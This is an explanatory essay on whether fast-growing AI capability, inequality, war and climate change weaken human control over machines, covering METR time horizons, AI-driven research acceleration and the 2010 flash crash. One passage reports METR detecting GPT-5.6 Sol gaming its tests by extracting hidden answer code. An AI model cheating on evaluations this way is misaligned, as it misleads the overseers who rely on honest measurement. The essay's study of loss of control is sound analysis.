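# Accelerating technology, inequality and human control over machines

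## What does the warning say, and who has made it?

Scientists, diplomats and religious leaders have warned for some years that people may lose control of the machines they build, and that the present state of the world makes this more likely. They say that machines, above all artificial intelligence (AI), are improving faster than people's means of directing them. They also say that economic inequality, war and climate change erode the trust and cooperation people need to keep machines under control.

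Fear of runaway machines is older than the computer. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Samuel Butler explored the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited the novel in a piece published after his death. People who warn about inequality or climate change alongside runaway machines rarely explain how the problems are connected. Someone who lists AI, war and inequality together may mean that one causes another, or only that all of them are bad, and these two claims need quite different evidence.

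### Six premises

Written out as an argument, the warning looks like this:

1. The capability of machines grows exponentially.
2. The means by which people control machines grow more slowly.
3. So control eventually fails.
4. Economic inequality weakens control further.
5. War, and the rivalry between states that leads to it, weakens control further.
6. Climate change weakens control further.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. In everyday speech, "exponentially" often just means "fast". Suppose machine capability doubles every year, the means of control double every two years, and both start at the same level. After ten years, capability has grown 1,024-fold and the means of control 32-fold, which leaves control at one thirty-second of capability. The ratio of control to capability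 keeps falling as long as both trends last.

Premise 3 follows from this arithmetic only if control breaks down once the gap passes a certain size, and whether it does depends on the kind of control. Cutting the power to a data centre takes the same effort whatever software runs there, though it stops the software only if no copy runs elsewhere. But overseers can't read every line of code a machine writes once it writes faster than they read. Growth could also level off before the gap becomes dangerous.

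Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, but premise 2 is much harder to test because there is no common unit for adding up laws, safety researchers and off switches. Premise 3 is a forecast, and the doubts about the first two premises apply to it too. Premises 4 to 6 are also empirical, and each combines two claims. Premise 4, for instance, matters for the future only if inequality is high or rising *and* if inequality weakens people's control over machines. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, and it is easily mistaken for evidence of the second. Similarly, a graph of rising temperatures is good evidence about the climate but doesn't show whether climate change affects the oversight of AI.

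The two halves of the argument are independent. Premises 1 to 3 could hold in a peaceful and equal world with a stable climate, because speed alone would defeat control there too. Premises 4 to 6 could hold even if 1 to 3 were false, for example if a government at war handed decisions to machines that had barely improved in years. Joining the two halves is also odd, because if control is bound to fail, inequality, war and climate change can only hasten the failure or make it worse. These problems matter most to someone who thinks control might still succeed.

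### Control, and what it means to lose it

Control over machines is people's ability to decide what AI systems do, notice when the systems do something else, and correct or stop them. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an engineer may have a working off switch but not realize that the system needs to be stopped.

Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against what people want and people cannot regain control of them. Official definitions differ over how permanent the state has to be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets this beside an older definition from the International AI Safety Report, in which there is "no clear path to regaining control".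 The newer *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its whole scheme for emergency response on the distinction between costly and impossible, because a society can prepare only for a recovery that is possible. The paper adds that even cases where recovery is impossible would vary in severity and need not end in extinction.

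A loss of control can also be local or general. A local loss concerns one system, such as a program that keeps deleting files after its user has told it to stop. A general loss, the kind predicted in premise 3, concerns society as a whole. Many local losses do not add up to a general one if people recover from each of them. A general loss could also happen without a machine outwitting its makers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that people could release highly autonomous systems on purpose. They would then lose control by their own decision, and no gap in speed would be needed to explain the loss.

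The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records wide disagreement among experts about how likely these scenarios are and how severe they would be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates their plausibility as weak on present evidence, but still recommends that governments monitor the abilities that would make them possible.

The debate also refers constantly to AI agents and frontier developers. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Unlike a program that only answers questions and leaves any action to a person, an agent acts on its own, and its user may check what it did only afterwards or not at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that when several agents work together, it can be hard to find out when and how something went wrong. A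 frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Control over machines rests first with the staff of a handful of these companies.

Finally, a hazard differs from a risk factor. A hazard can do the harm itself, while a risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely. A forest fire is a hazard, and the drought that dried the timber is a risk factor. The six premises treat AI as the hazard and inequality, war and climate change as risk factors, although nuclear war and extreme heat are also hazards in their own right. A text that lists war, climate change and AI as three great dangers treats them all as hazards. It supports premises 5 and 6 only if it also explains how one of these dangers makes another worse.

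### Four statements

Four public texts contain large parts of the warning. In December 2016, after the British vote to leave the European Union and the election of Donald Trump, the physicist Hawking (2016) addressed his fellow members of the elite in a Guardian article, *This is the most dangerous time for our planet*. On 15 January 2026 the UN Secretary-General gave his last annual speech on priorities, which the UN published as Guterres (2026), *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly*. Twelve days later the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the annual statement that accompanies the Doomsday Clock. On 15 May 2026 Leo XIV signed the fourth text, the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI.

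Founders of the Bulletin had worked on the first atomic bombs, and since 1947 the magazine has used the Clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. Its Science and Security Board sets the hands each year, in consultation with sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. The 2026 setting of 85 seconds to midnight is the closest ever. The figure is a judgment, not a probability, and the Bulletin has always said it intends the Clock to spur action, as UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports. Each of the four texts gives the view of one person or one board, whereas the World Economic Forum's yearly risk survey gathers ratings from many respondents.

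Premise by premise, the three shorter texts compare as follows.

| Premise | Hawking | Guterres | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exponential capability | "Accelerating" change, as a threat to jobs | No claim about speed | Claimed for AI tools in biology |
| 2. Slower means of control | Absent | Outdated institutions, in general | Governments and firms neglect safety |
| 3. Control fails | Absent | A demand that humanity steer technology | No forecast, but a warning about nuclear command |
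| 4. Inequality | Hinders cooperation on the environment | Gives a few companies power over AI | Absent |
| 5. War and rivalry | Absent | A danger with roots in poverty | Speeds up military AI and blocks agreement |
| 6. Climate change | A danger that demands cooperation | Inflames conflict | A danger in itself |

### Speed, and the failure of control

These texts give very little support to the claim underlying the whole argument. Only the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses the word "exponentially" of AI. In the biology section of the printed version of its *2026 doomsday clock statement* (2026), the board writes that language models for biology and tools for biological design grew exponentially in power over the past year. The passage contains no measurement or doubling time, so the word conveys alarm more than a rate. Hawking mentioned accelerating technological change as something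 voters had good reason to worry about.

Premise 2 has better support. Of the four texts, Leo XIV's encyclical comes closest to stating it outright. Paragraph 106 contrasts the speed of technology with the slowness of institutions, a mismatch that scholars of technology law call the pacing problem. This difference in pace does not establish premise 3, because a slow institution can still control a fast machine if it has the right power, such as the power to refuse a licence. Guterres made a similar-sounding complaint, but about the Security Council and the international financial institutions, when he told the Assembly that "1945 problem-solving will not solve 2026 problems".

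The Bulletin's board describes means of control that lag because people with power choose to neglect or remove them, rather than because institutions are slow. In its section on disruptive technologies, it notes that the Trump administration revoked an executive order on AI safety, and that the American government and industry lobbyists were pressing the European Union to delay or roll back parts of its AI Act. In the printed version, the board adds that private companies have few if any incentives to put guardrails first. This account is gloomier in one way but more hopeful in another, because a later government can reverse a choice, whereas a natural law of institutional slowness would bind every government.

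None of the three shorter texts predicts that control over machines will fail. The Bulletin comes closest, in a passage on nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human will always make the final decision to use them, but allowed that the military might build AI into the systems that advise that human. The board replied that even then, depending too heavily on "black-box systems", whose workings nobody can inspect, could be a serious danger. A commander in that position would still make the decision but would be unable to tell that the advice was wrong. This concern is about a single use of AI, not a general loss of control. The Bulletin also contradicts premise 3 when it says its work on man-made threats rests on the belief that "because humans created them, we can control them".

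Hawking's 2016 Guardian article doesn't include the warning about runaway machines that he is remembered for, and it mentions AI only as a destroyer of jobs. He had given that warning a year earlier, while answering questions from the public. In *Stephen Hawking: ‘Technology seems to drive inequality’*, Hawking (2015) reasoned that extra resources improve a machine's chances of reaching whatever goal it has, which is bad for the humans who held those resources before. Cambridge's centre for the study of existential risk, which Hawking advised, presented the 2016 article as being about threats to human survival, in CSER's *Hawking on existential risk, inequality, and humility* (2016). But the passage it quoted lists climate change, food production, overpopulation, the loss of other species, epidemic disease and the acidification of the oceans, and doesn't mention AI.

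### Inequality

Hawking argued in 2016 that automation had destroyed factory jobs and that AI would extend the destruction into the middle classes, while internet platforms let tiny groups earn enormous profits and employ few people. Both widen inequality, he said, and anyone with a phone can now see how the rich live. Some of the poor move to cities and then abroad, their arrival strains the countries that receive them, and populism grows. He argued that a divided world then cannot cooperate against its environmental dangers when it most needs to.

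The chain starts with machines and ends with the climate, and does not include control over machines. Its opening links run from technology to inequality, the reverse of premise 4. Both could be true, in which case each would feed the other. The article is weak evidence, since Hawking took his economic reading of the two votes from what "everyone seems to agree" and gave no figures for wages or wealth. The Christian Science Monitor's *What Stephen Hawking learned from Brexit and Donald Trump* described the link between social upheaval and environmental danger as bad timing. That somewhat understates his view, since he held that the upheaval gets in the way of the remedy.

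Hawking's answers of 2015 come closer to premise 4. He wrote that machines could give everyone a life of leisure if people shared the wealth, or leave most people miserably poor if the owners of the machines lobbied successfully against sharing it. In the second case, the owners use their wealth to gain political power that protects it. The same reasoning would apply to human control over machines if the owners lobbied against safety rules instead of taxes.

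Guterres took something like that step in January 2026. He said that greed and inequality "amplified" the dangers states create by breaking international law. He put the richest one per cent's share of financial assets at 43 per cent, and said that the very rich and their companies now influence economies, information and "even the rules that govern us all". His leading example was AI, which he considered too consequential for a few companies to control. He was making a causal claim, that wealth buys influence over rules. Because rules are among the means of control, this claim supports premise 4 better than any of the other statements.

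Guterres's worry is still different from premise 3, because he objected to too few people having control, not to nobody having it. A frontier developer could keep its systems perfectly obedient and his objection would still apply, because the systems would be obeying the wrong people, or too few of them. His example, children under "the tyranny of the algorithm", concerns software that holds attention just as its owners built it to do. His speech leads to the warning only if one adds that companies with so much influence will use it to escape the oversight that would catch a dangerous system.

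Leo XIV linked the encyclical to the economy by signing it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of industrial workers. The Vatican pointed out the anniversary in its notice. The date places AI within the Church's teaching on labour and capital, though it is not itself an argument about control.

The Bulletin's main statement does not mention economic inequality. The aggravating condition it identifies is nationalistic autocracy, which fits the standard description of a risk factor. The rise of autocracies "is not in itself an existential threat", the Bulletin writes, but it acts as a "threat accelerant" because it impedes international cooperation and reduces accountability.

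### War and climate change

The Bulletin's board describes two ways in which rivalry between great powers adds to the risk from AI. First, it argues that a "winner-takes-all great power competition" is undermining the cooperation needed to reduce several risks, including the potential threat of AI. Second, in the section on nuclear risk, it says that leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing have come to think about nuclear weapons in terms of superiority, and that this attitude is spreading to other fields, including a race to deploy new military uses of AI. Both mechanisms amount to premise 5. The board asserts them without testing them. It blames the revocation of the executive order on AI safety on a preference for innovation, but the revocation could have domestic causes as easily as foreign ones.

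Guterres treated war mainly as a result of other problems. He said it was no coincidence that nine of the ten countries with the lowest human development scores were in conflict. That figure fits his view that poverty causes war, but it is equally consistent with war causing poverty. He did not connect war to AI.

Guterres also did not link climate change to control over machines. He called climate change a "threat multiplier" because it inflames tensions over land, water and food and drives people from their homes, and the threat it multiplies in his speech is conflict. This could support premise 6 by way of premise 5: a hotter climate brings more conflict, and conflict weakens control over machines. Neither Guterres nor Hawking nor the Bulletin's board offers a more direct link. The board describes an influence in the other direction, in which AI floods public debate with false information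 and makes it harder for societies to deal with climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

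## Is technology advancing exponentially?

Premise 1 is that the capability of machines grows exponentially. Testing it requires a quantity measured in the same way for several years, and its doubling time. The doubling time matters because exponential growth can be slow. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double.

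Researchers have reported doubling times of both seven months and four months for the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Starting from one-hour tasks, the length would reach about 11 hours after two years at the slower rate and 64 hours, more than a week and a half of full-time work, at the faster rate.

### METR's time horizons

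The task length in this example is called a time horizon. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, AI researchers and Wall Street investors now study METR's chart of time horizons very closely.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR plots the agent's successes against task length and fits a curve that falls from near-certain success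 on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Its 80 per cent time horizon, read from the same curve, is much shorter.

A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every time on another third.

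Most of the values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
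| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. The 2025 paper had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time for this possible faster growth at four months. The estimates differ mainly because they start from different dates. The choice of start date greatly affects forecasts, since the horizon grows a little over threefold a year if it doubles every seven months, but tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

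### Above 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more. Lee points out that because Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. The doubling time since 2024 depends heavily on these recent, uncertain values. When METR (2026) re-estimated the models' horizons on a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but the trend changed somewhat.

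Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected it exploiting faults in the test environment more often than any public model it had evaluated on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating attempts, but did not endorse either estimate.

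*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder set of tests that METR published on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

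The same models did badly where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers improve models by rewarding correct answers. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but much less well for decisions such as which research direction to pursue.

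### Benchmarks and real work

Well before November, critics had complained that the tasks were too narrow. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against others, and very few penalise mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that 50 per cent success is a low bar for software people have to rely on. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon falls from at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success to about four hours at 80 per cent.

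METR concedes much of this. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone assesses the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. But these objections bear more on how long the time horizons are than on how fast they are growing. The 80 per cent horizon has grown about as fast as the 50 per cent horizon. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, in a study whose tasks included self-driving and operating a computer.

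In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam disputes the slope too. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about the work their researchers give to AI agents. The agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raises OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Projections from benchmarks are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

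His evidence on the level of performance is strong, since it comes from real work in the field where AI companies most want their models to succeed. His evidence on the rate of improvement is weaker, because it covers only a few months at one company, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they handed over harder work, the success rate would understate the progress. OpenAI's own figures show rapid change at a lower standard of reliability. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent.

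### A straight line and a curve

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Gaining the same number of points every year is linear growth, so AI is not improving exponentially on this index.

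The models' progress on the index is nevertheless consistent with the growth in their time horizon. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, close to METR's recent rate. A steady rise in the index would thus correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon, just as a steady rise in earthquake magnitude corresponds to exponential growth in ground motion, which increases tenfold with each whole step.

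Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale shows the true shape of progress, because capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always marks the same difference in temperature. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, since a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in ability or hardly any. Hours of human work measure the task rather than the model's ability, and nobody knows whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks takes as much extra ability as going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

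Taken literally, then, premise 1 cannot be tested. Narrower claims about quantities with real units can be, and several of those quantities do grow exponentially. The world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch figures in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Neither series measures ability, because computing power is an input and revenue depends on what customers will pay.

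### Kurzweil's law and the cost of ideas

Long before METR's chart, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that technology as a whole advances exponentially. In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", he argued that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress compounds and even its rate of growth rises. He expected the twenty-first century to bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. His best-known forecasts, recorded in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), are that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 humans will merge with machines, multiplying human intelligence a billionfold. In 2010 Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 per cent, but some independent estimates are much lower.

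Kurzweil's main example was computing, where the number of components on a chip doubled at a regular pace for more than 50 years, a pattern known as Moore's law. The usual objection is that technologies follow S-curves, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as it nears some limit. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Kurzweil accepted this for single technologies but expected a new one to take over whenever an old one flattened, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. That is a fair description of how computing developed, but it doesn't explain why a successor must always arrive in time or why other fields should resemble computing.

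METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its time horizons because it sees no slowdown in them. With only the early part of the curve to go on, tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings, so the absence of a visible ceiling is weak evidence that there is none. Chips and electricity are the obvious candidates for what might limit growth. If the stock of computing power kept doubling every seven months for another five years, it would grow to about 380 times its present size, and factories, power stations and investors would all have to keep pace.

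The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors raised a more general objection in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). They compared progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. Chips kept to Moore's law, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry sustained the pace by hiring ever more people, which it could not do for ever. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

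Diminishing returns slow technological progress, but AI might offset them if it can do the research. World Commerce Review describes a contest between diminishing returns and machines that improve themselves.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

People call this push recursive self-improvement, but they use the term loosely. According to a note for METR (2026), some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development, and others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Some feedback plainly exists, but its strength is disputed. The effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link, according to the note.

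The companies' own figures mostly describe how much AI they use. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company introduced its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, however. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when asked to monitor a training run, but only 25 per cent of the time when asked to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's specialists told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people.

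The most direct evidence comes from outside auditors, but little of it is public. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power for training as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it considers that share uncertain. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the core stages of training entirely by itself.

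Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and the evidence they can check has other possible explanations. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on a few models that Anthropic had not released. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change.

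In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in a risk report, because the sample was small and people are poorly calibrated on such questions. METR has also run a small experiment, which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*. Volunteers in a public contest have cut the time to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1 per cent improvement cost about $2,500 in human work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the record. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Agents tended to be cheaper than people for small gains and more expensive for large ones. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot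 that helps with an apple harvest to examine the common remark that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit.

Even a doubled pace at Anthropic would not settle whether the process can run away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop with three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. He thinks the study shows that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The study also counts against economists who expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to block the second step from the start. But the shortage could still come later, and he thinks an explosion is far from inevitable. The METR note found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

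### Beyond the laboratory

A better model changes the wider economy little until firms reorganise their work around it. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argued after the Mythos result that a new record for autonomy would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control of their work. METR's description of its tests helps explain their caution. The tasks resemble work that a new hire who knows nothing about the firm could do from written instructions, whereas most jobs depend on other people and on goals that a computer cannot score.

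There is good evidence of fast growth in the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, and in AI computing power and revenue. No comparable measure covers technology in general. The closest one economists have is output per hour of work, which has grown by about one or two per cent a year in rich countries for decades. That growth is also exponential, but much slower than the growth in AI.

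## Why would faster technology weaken human control?

Faster technology weakens human control only if some part of controlling it falls behind. People may react too slowly to stop a machine that is already acting, institutions may change their rules too late, or testers may need longer to examine a model than its developer needs to replace it. Without such a delay, a technology can improve exponentially and stay under human control. Computer chips did so for half a century, and their owners could still switch them off.

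### Machines that act before people can intervene

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic account of slow human reactions in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that even if people could in principle understand anything a machine does, they might understand it only long after the machine has finished, just as a driver may see a wall too late to avoid hitting it. He was answering people who thought humans could always interfere with a machine because nothing can come out of it that nobody put in. In reply, he pointed to programs that learned to play draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, beat the people who had programmed them.

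Wiener also explained why an off switch isn't enough. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. Even a slow machine can cause this difficulty if problems develop faster than the operator learns of them. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

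A real case occurred on 6 May 2010, fifty years to the day after *Science* published Wiener's article. In the "flash crash" that afternoon, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the staffs of the federal regulators for shares (the SEC) and futures (the CFTC), reconstructs the afternoon second by second. The trouble began with the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

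| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini price falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software halts trading in the E-Mini for five seconds |
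| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon begins to rise |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell very quickly, then began passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. The program sold everything in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

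The last part of the fall was too fast for anyone to step in. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange, said the final drop of 12.75 points took about half a second. A rule that people had written beforehand stopped it. The CFTC explained soon after the crash that the exchange's software pauses trading when it detects waiting orders that could set off a cascade of automatic sales. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the five-second pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company was praising its own product, but the regulators' staffs also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted the official account of what caused the crash, which is a separate question from what ended it.

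Automatic pauses helped less in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms had built pauses into their own systems, and many of these took effect at once at about 2:45. Staff then had to work out whether the prices on their screens were real, and many firms withdrew from trading altogether. With so few buyers left, some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. The single pause that had helped a whole market lasted five seconds, and according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, advisers to the regulators thought that might be too short if major news broke.

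The case is evidence that people can sometimes control machines that act faster than they do. But the exchange had two advantages that the user of an AI agent often lacks. It could describe the danger in numbers, as a pattern of prices and orders, whereas no single number shows that an agent has begun to misuse a company's files. It could also undo the worst of the damage afterwards, but nobody can make a leaked password secret again.

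### Institutions that change late

Scholars studied how slowly institutions adapt to technology long before they worried about AI. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in tools or machines and the changes in customs and laws it requires. In one of his examples, factory machinery maimed American workers for decades before states passed laws to compensate them.

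David Collingridge added in 1980 that delay can make a problem much harder to solve. In *A Dangerous Master*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach (2015) summarises what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm appears, the economy and society depend on it so much that it is very hard to change. Wallach thinks this is too simple, because every technology passes through moments when a small intervention can greatly alter its later course. His example is the US Supreme Court's 2013 decision that nobody could patent human genes, made when people believed that patents already covered 44 per cent of them. He and the law professor Gary Marchant propose committees that would watch over a technology, point out gaps in its oversight and fill them, where possible, with lighter measures than legislation.

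The pacing problem is the part of cultural lag that concerns law. It doesn't depend on exponential growth. Wallach is sceptical of forecasts that machines will soon far exceed human intelligence, but he believes the gap between technologies and their oversight is widening "whether exponential or not".

Institutions act at very different speeds. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. In that time, METR's time horizon doubles between five and six times at the slower of its two estimated rates. By contrast, the SEC approved automatic trading pauses for S&P 500 shares on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash. Trading in a share would stop for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within the previous five. The SEC could act quickly because it already had the necessary powers, knew what to measure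 and had just seen the damage. A parliament that wants to regulate AI may have none of these advantages.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument to a future in which AI speeds up research. It describes a twentieth century in which events unfolded ten times as fast while people thought at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier. The mismatch would be the same if technology kept its actual pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

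The paper describes well what a tenfold acceleration would do to governments, but that description is not evidence that one is coming. Its forecast that AI will deliver a century of technological progress in under a decade depends on AI taking over most research. The paper also does not claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

### Tests that take longer than a model lasts

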